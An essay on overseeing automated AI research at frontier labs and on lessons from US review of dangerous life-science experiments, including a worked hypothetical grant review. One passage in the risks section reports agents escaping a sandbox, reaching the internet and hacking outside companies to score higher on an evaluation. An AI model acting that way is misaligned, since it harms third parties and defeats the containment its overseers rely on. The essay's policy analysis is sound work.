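# Overseeing Automated AI Research: Lessons from the Review of Dangerous Life-Science Experiments

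## What it means for AI to do AI research, and why oversight is proposed

In automated AI R&D, AI systems do some or all of the research and engineering that produces or improves AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already work this way. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hand a large part of the work on the next model to current models. If the next model is better at that work, it can help build an even better successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring an "intelligence explosion".

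Much of this happens out of public sight, through internal deployment, in which a company uses a model itself, often before or without releasing it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. One of its findings was that outsiders know almost nothing about the automation of AI research beyond what the companies volunteer. The companies have disclosed much more since then, and most of the figures below come from them.

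### How a frontier model is made, and which steps AI does

A new model starts with someone's idea, such as a different training method or a new kind of data. Researchers design a small experiment to test it. Engineers write the code, collect or generate the data, start the run on a cluster of chips and watch for crashes. They then run evaluations, which test what the resulting model can do and how it behaves. Someone reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, try a variant or build it into the large training run that produces the next product. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides this work into six phases, borrowed from the research nonprofit Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

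Automation has advanced furthest in the building phase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar claims from two rivals: 75% of new code at Google, with engineers approving it, and 80% at OpenAI. These figures are not fully comparable, because Google's includes a lot of software unrelated to AI research. Counting lines of code also gives trivial changes the same weight as important ones. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

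Building also includes making the material that models train on, such as reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. One company employee told the CSET workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of these environments, far more than he could have made himself.

The best evidence that AI can run experiments comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Staff give the model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and the measure of success are set in advance, so the test measures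 execution but not the choice of goal. Repairs are getting faster too. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag. Anthropic estimates that the same job would have taken a person two to three days.

AI does much of the evaluating too. Toner and colleagues describe how language models now filter training data and grade other models' answers on a massive scale. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks each proposed code change before it is merged, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Some published statistics also rely on AI assessments. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for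 its own success rates. An outsider who wants to check these figures has to trust one AI system's assessment of another, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

Deciding what to try next is still mostly a human job. At OpenAI, people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal part of what the company's coding agents (models that run code and carry out tasks over many steps) produce. Anthropic tried to measure whether this is changing. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only what came before the detour, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's choice with the person's. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of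 November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human was known to have erred, the rise over five months is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't estimate how often Claude chooses better than a researcher.

In one case the agents ran nearly a whole project. Anthropic gave a group of them an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and at a computing cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale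 models.

The broadest measure so far dates from September 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from 1% in March, and collaborates on more than 90%, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. On Epoch AI's scale, "leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all three without understanding the work. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion actions, or about one in 47,000.

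OpenAI instead compares agent-workdays with human workdays. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, counted as eight hours each, for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at public prices. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October estimate that this spending has recently doubled about once a month. Humans still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" and wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of 60% or more that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

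### Whether progress has sped up

None of this settles whether AI itself is improving faster as a result. An engineer who merges eight times as much code does not produce models eight times as quickly, because code is only part of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). As a hypothetical example, if AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the whole would go only five times as fast. At the companies, the part that stays slow might be human review, research judgment or the supply of chips.

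Anthropic thinks the trend has already steepened. It reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete alone now doubles about every four months, rather than every seven as before. In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic supposes the true figure is somewhat lower. This is plausible, since The Decoder notes that research by the evaluation nonprofit METR shows developers tend to overestimate how much AI improves their productivity. By August Anthropic's assessment was more restrained. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes a risk report in which the company says its research is significantly faster with AI, but does not yet believe it is twice as fast.

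A fourfold gain in staff productivity is compatible with a less than twofold gain in research progress if the bottlenecks are bad enough, and how bad they are is in dispute. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through this channel would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, doubts this estimate. Ten times a fourfold gain would be fortyfold, which on its view would far more than double the pace of research. It guesses that about fivefold would be enough. If so, and if the staff's fourfold estimate is right, the doubling is close. The size of the staff gain is also unsettled, because nobody has a trustworthy measurement of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's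 models up to Opus 4.6, makes the related criticism that the company's argument overlooks the possibility that research speeds up substantially well before full automation.

Outside evidence is mixed on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. That was ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, and it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that progress can accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing the research. As of August 2026, Epoch AI saw no speed-up from automation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November, mainly because it estimated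 that AI already speeds up one company's research. Both groups could be right, since faster research takes a while to show up in released models.

Toner and colleagues found that the experts at their workshop often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. Some expected each gain in automation to feed the next, so that a productivity boost of 20% became tenfold and then a thousandfold. Others expected the same automation but with diminishing returns, so that capabilities level off early. A third group had Amdahl's law in mind, by which the tasks that aren't automated limit the overall speedup. The fourth picture was an expanding pie, in which progress may be very fast but researchers keep finding that it needs new contributions only people can make. Toner and colleagues also found that early evidence may not be enough to show which picture is right. When a model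 struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, one observer sees a limit of its intelligence and another sees poor software tools that someone will soon fix.

Some sceptics see AI tools in human-run research as mundane, like modern programming languages in place of machine code or spreadsheets in place of paper. The better defenders of this view accept the figures but suspect that the tasks AI has taken over are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them will stall when it reaches harder ones. OpenAI's agents do little planning, which fits this view. Anthropic answers that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is now good at this. The comparison with spreadsheets, which don't design experiments, was easier to accept in March 2026, when Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research, than in August. Still, nobody has shown that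 the remaining human part of the research is shrinking towards zero, and the sceptics' argument requires only that some of it resist automation.

### The risks that people fear

The simplest worry is that if models improve faster, governments, security teams and the companies themselves will have less time to notice a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking or help with biological weapons, and to prepare for it. An incident in the summer of 2026 gave this worry some support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. After the escape, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences.

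Automated research could in principle speed up safety work too, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for pursuing it. The supervision experiment at Anthropic, for example, was safety research. But Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt safety would keep pace with capability, and OpenAI concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", where "aligned" means that the system reliably follows human intentions and values. Anthropic's use of computing power gives a rough idea of the balance between safety and capability research. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. For the research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work.

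Another worry is that people will lose understanding and control of the research even if its pace hardly changes. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for an expert to follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well. A flaw that reviewers miss can end up inside a trained model, where it is hard to remove and may be impossible to detect. Some participants at the CSET workshop also imagined AI systems using the research process to advance unwanted goals, which Toner and colleagues present as the more speculative case. People could lose their understanding of the research even if AI systems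 had no such goals. Researchers' own testimony supports this concern, although testimony from a few people cannot show how common the problem is.

The third fear concerns power. A company whose best model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model to itself, which would widen the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can see. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and lists mass surveillance and tailored influence campaigns among the possible uses. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate in secret inside a company until the effects arrive all at once. This fear is based on incentives and has much less observed evidence behind it than the other two. It also depends on whether a system that excels at AI research would be good at anything else. Some workshop participants thought it obviously would be, but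 others expected such a system to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could do much in manufacturing or medicine. That delay would leave time to respond.

Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of the 25 AI researchers surveyed by Field, Douglas and Krueger ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. Several also doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line around it.

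### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi reproduces much of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance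 tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Anthropic had gone further earlier in the year by arguing for a verifiable global pause mechanism, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Asking for less probably helped to gather so many signatories from rival companies, but the request leaves out the hard parts: what counts as automated AI development, how much automation would be too much, who would decide to slow down, and what exactly would slow.

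OpenAI's August data show that the last gap matters in practice. When the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, and the total hardly changed. A rule that slows work on one model may just shift researchers and their agents to another.

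Within days, Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*, 2026). In September, the state legislators behind several frontier AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

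### Why the comparison is with the life sciences

A safety test of a finished model comes too late for many of the risks above, because the company may already have been using the model in its own research for some time. Oversight would therefore have to cover the research itself, before anyone knows what it will produce.

Biologists and their funders have dealt with a similar problem for years. An experiment that alters a virus may yield a vaccine, a more dangerous virus or nothing of interest, and a reviewer has to judge it before the work begins. The American rules for dual-use research of concern therefore cover life-science research whose results people could reasonably be expected to misapply directly, with serious and widespread harm. Since July 2026 the US government has also refused to fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one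 of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. For both categories, officials had to define the research that worries them, and someone has to apply those definitions to projects whose outcomes are uncertain. Anthropic's 30,000 agents start their experiments without even the written proposal that a biologist submits to a committee.

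## How the United States reviews dangerous life-science research

A biologist who wants US federal money must now declare in writing, before the work starts, whether the experiment could make a microbe or toxin more dangerous. The government developed this rule over about 25 years, mostly by fixing the problems that each new controversy exposed. Wolinetz (2024), a former policy official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, told the Senate that each policy was a reaction to the threat people perceived at the time, and that officials had spent years on each one.

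### The bird flu papers and the first DURC policies

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted who could hold certain dangerous microbes and toxins. Laboratories had to register with the government, and researchers had to pass background checks. But the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) points out that these laws govern the handling of pathogens and set no rules for sharing results. A scientist with a clean record and a secure laboratory could still discover and publish something that would help an attacker. In 2005 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise on such research. Two years later the board proposed dual-use research of concern (DURC) as a separate category, intended for only a small set of experiments.

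That proposal had not become government policy by 2011, when two NIH-funded teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. H5N1 can kill people but seldom spreads between them, and the experiments suggested that this could change. The teams had already finished the work and written their papers, so publication was the only step left to control. In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously recommended against publishing the papers unless the teams removed parts of their methods. It also recommended finding a way to give the full details to researchers with a legitimate need.

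The advice caused an uproar among scientists. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers voluntarily halted their work until January 2013. The board had already changed its mind in March 2012, when it recommended publishing revised versions of both papers, partly because it had learned more about the experiments and partly because the government had no power to make anyone withhold the deleted passages. The following month, a new charter removed the board's role in reviewing specific experiments.

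A government can do little once the results exist. The first DURC policy, released on March 29, 2012, therefore moved the review earlier. It required agencies to check the research they funded for work that combined any of 15 listed agents and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment. The researcher made a first assessment and, where necessary, agreed on a plan with the funder to reduce the risk. The plan could limit where and how the results appeared, or include a request for voluntary redactions. By the time the National Academies wrote about such redactions in 2017, no agency had reported using one, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

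The second DURC policy, of September 2014, gave universities and other institutions a formal role in the review. Each institution doing this kind of work needed an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that reviews its own researchers' risky projects. ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies*, an official chronology, explains that institutions know the research in their own facilities best. (ASPR is the preparedness arm of the Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, which also includes NIH.) The policy kept the same 15 agents. The Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) noted that these did not include the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and that one campus was already looking beyond the list.

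In February 2013, HHS began reviewing proposals before funding them if it expected the research to produce H5N1 viruses that could spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. The same experiment with a different virus did not require this review.

### The funding pause and what followed it

In the summer of 2014, several federal laboratories had serious safety lapses, and the main worry about gain-of-function research shifted from deliberate misuse towards accidents. In October, the White House paused funding for experiments that agencies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Officials wanted time to decide which studies should go ahead and under what conditions.

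One NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed had to stop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Follow-up letters to some institutions clarified which projects the pause covered. More than ten years later, the research service still could not establish with certainty which projects had ultimately stopped. Such a limited record makes the pause hard to evaluate.

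The pause lasted over three years at HHS. The NSABB spent much of that time on recommendations, and in January 2017 the White House let any agency lift its own pause by setting up a review of proposals for research that it expected would create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are microbes that could start a pandemic and that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent. HHS did this in December 2017 with a framework called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". The framework replaced the H5N1 rule and covered a wider range of pathogens.

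HHS remained the only agency to set up such a review, and the only one that has since reported funding research of this kind. The other agencies may have funded none, but an agency without a review process is also less likely to notice when it funds such research.

The COVID-19 pandemic led to the next change in the rules. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, and reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered it. Critics thought both should have. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the policy that OSTP released in May 2024 to the pandemic and the concern over this work. That policy merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one system with two categories of research. It would have sent more studies to special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an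 epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules as too weak, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was mainly disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the research under review.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts told Science that the wording was vague enough to delay promising, low-risk studies.

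For more than a year, it was hard to tell which rules applied. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy was supposed to take over. UConn Health, the University of Connecticut's medical campus, told researchers on its *Institutional Review Entity (IRE)* page that it was waiting for guidance. Other committees carried on. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which the Texas institution approved in January of that year, still cited federal policy on DURC and enhanced pathogens as the committee's mandate.

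The suspension stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some antibody studies also stopped. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is quite different from the pandemic viruses that had driven the debate since 2011.

OSTP's 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy, and Reason (2025) quoted a critic who saw no practical reason for the delay. OSTP approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and the White House published it on July 28.

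The new policy differs from its predecessors in two major ways. First, it forbids dangerous work that earlier policies only put under supervision. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), called it the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research. The ban covers only federal funding, since a law binding everyone would need Congress. Second, the policy drops the list of agents. Its seven forbidden outcomes nearly match the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, but they apply to any biological agent.

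Scientists have been less welcoming than they were in 2024. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, the critic who gave the A minus, now thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself. Its strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and better training instead.

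### One proposal under the 2026 policy

Suppose a microbiologist named Lind, at an American university, is studying a promising new antibiotic for tuberculosis. She wants NIH to fund a study that exposes the bacteria to the drug for several months to see how long it keeps working. She doesn't want to breed resistant bacteria, but a few might survive and multiply. Resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes.

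**Attestation.** Before she submits anything, Lind must sign a statement classifying her study as DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither. A study is DGOF research, which the government won't fund, if it could seriously harm society and either aims at one of the outcomes or runs a substantial risk of producing one. It is potential DGOF research, which can receive money after review, if one of the outcomes is only possible but experts would not call its likelihood trivial. Lind attests that hers is potential DGOF research. A colleague who signs a negative attestation, stating that a project is neither, skips most of the remaining steps unless the university or the agency disagrees or a later audit selects the project.

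**The first analysis.** Lind then works with her university's IRE on an initial risk-benefit analysis. The committee must have at least five members with enough expertise to review such research, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to add people from the local community. The benefit of Lind's experiment is early warning that the drug may fail, and the risk is that a resistant strain infects someone in the laboratory and spreads. The university official who serves as the institutional contact for DGOF research certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the university attests that Lind has classified the experiment correctly.

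**The agency's check.** NIH reviews the attestations for every life-science proposal it is considering funding, including the negative ones, and looks for risky projects that researchers and universities have failed to flag. If it decides that Lind's study is DGOF research, it stops considering the application. If it agrees with her and still wants to fund the study, it notifies the university and the federal review board and asks for a full assessment. Waiting until this stage saves Lind the larger task if her proposal isn't strong enough scientifically to win a grant.

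**The full assessment and the mitigation plan.** Under the 2012 policy, a mitigation plan let DURC go ahead with less risk. The U.S. government's new definition is stricter, because the plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. Lind might use a weakened laboratory strain, test the surviving bacteria early, and destroy resistant cultures instead of storing them. She must also describe safeguards, such as cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and notice to a journal before she sends it a manuscript.

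The definition adds that this is not a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, that wording would exclude Lind's study, even though another part of the same policy permits potential DGOF research after review. The drafters presumably meant, but did not write, that a plan must remove the danger from a project.

**The federal board.** NIH passes the documents to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single board for the whole government. Its members are to include officials and experts in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and the board must publish their names. Intelligence agencies may contribute what they know. The board should send its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the material, "to the extent practicable". It can finish within 30 days if the work responds to a declared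 health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The board also reports publicly once a year on its recommendations, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy.

Ninety days may be tolerable for a project that lasts years, but it is a long time in AI research. A single agent working around the clock could have completed Anthropic's entire supervision experiment in about 33 days.

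**The award.** NIH makes the final decision after the board gives its recommendation. If NIH funds the study, Lind and the IRE must accept the mitigation plan, and any changes from the board's review, as conditions of the grant. Lind and her university can lose their funding if these conditions are broken.

**Yearly re-evaluation.** At least once a year, the IRE checks that Lind is following the plan and that its safeguards still fit the work. NIH must approve any changes to the plan. Lind must also tell NIH if her aims or key staff change, and keep evaluating the study herself between reviews.

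**The duty to halt.** Eight months in, one of Lind's cultures starts growing at a dose of the drug that should have killed it. If the growth only raises the risk, she stops and notifies the IRE, the university's contact and NIH, who work out whether the plan needs changing or the project needs another review. If the study may now meet the definition of DGOF research, even if she isn't certain, she must stop immediately and notify all three within 24 hours. The same duty applies to biologists whose federally funded projects never went to the board.

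The last step depends almost entirely on Lind. The IRE might not look at her project again for months, so she has to notice the odd culture, understand what it means and report it, knowing that the report could end her study. Researchers can also be penalised for failing to recognise a problem, which encourages them to be careful but may also discourage them from looking closely.

If a foundation paid for Lind's study, her university would still have to evaluate it and report it to the government annually, as long as the university received federal life-science money for other work. The government would strongly encourage, but not require, a company with no federal funding to do the same. If Lind worked only on a computer, for example by predicting which mutations cause resistance, the ban would not apply unless a foreign entity of concern took part. The rules apply once someone proposes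 to make or modify the organism that the computer work suggested. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous biology. Instead, OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

### The timetable so far

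The policy sets its deadlines in days from its issuance. Counted from July 20, 2026, they are:

| Deadline | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | October 18, 2026 | Funding agencies set up the ITPRB |
| 120 days | November 17, 2026 | Funding agencies issue guidance to research institutions; officials publish a list of foreign entities of concern |
| 180 days | January 16, 2027 | Institutions have an IRE, a DGOF contact and a training programme; agencies write the new terms into grants and contracts |

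*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) counts from the public release instead, which moves each date back by eight days. On either count, the first two deadlines have passed. As of early December 2026, I found no readily available announcement that the ITPRB existed, NIH guidance to institutions, or list of foreign entities. This is weak evidence that the agencies missed their dates, because they may have acted without much publicity.

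The delay matters most to the researchers whose projects stopped in 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice published on the day of the release, keeps those projects on hold until both the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place. Until then, agencies cannot start putting them through the process that Lind's proposal went through. A project that stopped in the summer of 2025 could wait a year and a half before its review begins.

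The policy is unclear about how long agencies have to issue their guidance. The opening section gives department heads 180 days to issue "implementation guidance", but a later section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue it to research institutions. These could be two separate documents, one that changes an agency's own procedures and another that tells universities what to do. NIH's notice mentions only the 120 days. But the opening section also makes the end of the suspension depend on the departments' guidance, so an agency that took until mid-January could argue that it was on time.

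The policy is no clearer about who needs an IRE. In one place it requires one at institutions whose federally funded research has the potential for DGOF, and in another at every institution that receives any federal life-science money, which must be a far larger group. Cobb reads it the second way. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises "a single, clear standard", which is hard to reconcile with this lack of clarity.

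Some universities have a head start because they have had IREs since the DURC policies. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page already directs potential DGOF work to the university's IRE. However, it describes the ITPRB as belonging to each sponsor, while the policy provides for one board for the whole government. Such mistakes are easy to make while universities have only the policy text to work from.

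Lind would have to follow other rules too. The controls on select agents, which date back to the anthrax letters, remain in force. NIH (2026) has also proposed a biosafety policy to replace its guidelines on genetic engineering, which are nearly 50 years old. The draft covers all biohazards and is meant to reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research. The public comment period closed on October 19.

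### Outside the United States

No international body does the same job. In 2017 the National Academies found that no single institution had the mandate or the capacity to oversee DURC worldwide, and that none was giving it systematic attention. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, differs from the American rules in that much depends on what the work is for. It prohibits countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons but doesn't ban research on defences against them. Lind's study would raise no difficulty under the convention, however resistant her bacteria became.

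The United States regulates research in foreign laboratories mainly by attaching conditions to its funding. One of the H5N1 teams worked in the Netherlands, and NIH's terms applied there because NIH funded the work. The 2026 policy also uses funding conditions. It bars federal funds for life-science research in countries of concern and requires a check on safety oversight in other countries. A foreign laboratory that takes no American money can ignore these rules. The Fink report, a 2004 National Academies study, warned that domestic oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar.

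## Earlier proposals to apply life-science review to AI

Since at least 2023, researchers have suggested applying the life-science rules to AI. Most were thinking of a finished model that helps someone spread disinformation, break into computers or design a toxin. Automated AI R&D poses a different hazard, because each experiment may be harmless even though the process as a whole is dangerous.

### The DURC criteria rewritten for language models

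The most detailed proposal comes from two researchers at CEA-Saclay, a French government research centre. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, took the seven kinds of experiment that the NSABB had singled out in 2007 and wrote a counterpart to each for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In shortened form, the pairs are:

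| Biological research that… | Language model research that… |
|---|---|
| makes an agent or toxin more harmful | makes disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks more effective |
| disrupts immunity or weakens a vaccine | outpaces countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| helps an agent resist treatment or evade detection | leads to behaviour that people can't predict or detect |
| makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | helps disguise malicious code, or produces harmful text faster than people can control |
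| changes which hosts an agent can infect | cuts costs, so that more people can carry out attacks |
| makes a population more susceptible | makes people and professions depend on AI-generated content |
| creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | gives models new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

Some of these matches are loose. One pairs a virus with a wider host range, which has more possible victims, with a cheaper model, which has more possible attackers. The fourth row comes closest to the worry about automated research because it is about speed, but it refers to how quickly harmful text reaches the public.

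A bigger problem is that the criteria don't distinguish between projects. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on generative AI and language models counts as DURC in general, whereas the NSABB wanted the category to cover a small set of experiments. A committee that applied the table to an AI company's projects would learn little about which ones to examine first.

They don't want to prohibit the research. They recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, and red-teaming, in which independent people try to make a model do harm. Developers would publish the results alongside the model, check their training data, watermark what their models write, and follow rules that divide responsibility among developers, users and others. Apart from the data check, nearly all of these measures require an existing model, so the research that produced it would go unexamined.

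Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise several objections to their own proposal. Strict rules could stop researchers from sharing models openly, and small or little-known teams might struggle to comply. Earlier biosecurity guidance asked scientists to imagine "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen categories of damage, which working biologists found hard to apply. Weighing risks against benefits is also hard when a model has no specific purpose. It is easier for a single experiment in automated research, which usually has a clear goal, such as faster training code. But the value of that code depends on the model it helps to build, so if that model has no specific purpose, the experiment's benefits are hard to judge too. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also point out that governments can't use research funding to influence companies that don't need it.

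### Review before the research starts

Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants dual-use risks assessed earlier because AI is so difficult to govern. Researchers would work through checklists and pre-register their studies by recording their plans before starting. Research ethics committees, similar to those in medicine, would consider how others might misuse the work.

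The timing suits automated research, but the tools depend on someone knowing at the outset what the study will be. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, people could have pre-registered the problem and the scoring rules, but not the steps that the agents designed. An agent could also complete a checklist in seconds, leaving the company with the paperwork but none of the reflection that the checklist was meant to prompt.

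*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI in biology. Reviewers would assess the model's capabilities, its intended use and any safer alternatives before a project begins and again throughout it. The review would apply to work such as redesigning a virus with AI, but not to a company's use of AI to redesign AI systems.

*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (*Research Ethics*, 2026) discusses such research (DURC) across several fields and counts AI-designed toxins and autonomous weapons as examples. It assigns duties to researchers, employers, funders, journals, professional societies, governments and the international community, so that each can catch what the others miss. It argues that few if any of them do their part. For instance, few life scientists receive biosafety training, and very few universities have committees equipped to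 review DURC. It concludes that DURC as currently practised may be unethical.

The article notes that there is little research on how well each group performs. Its claim that a single failure can undermine the whole system is also in tension with the purpose of having many layers, which is to allow for one failing. For AI companies, the more serious problem is that several of the layers are missing. A frontier developer fills the roles of three of the seven groups, because it employs the researchers, pays for the work and decides whether to publish it.

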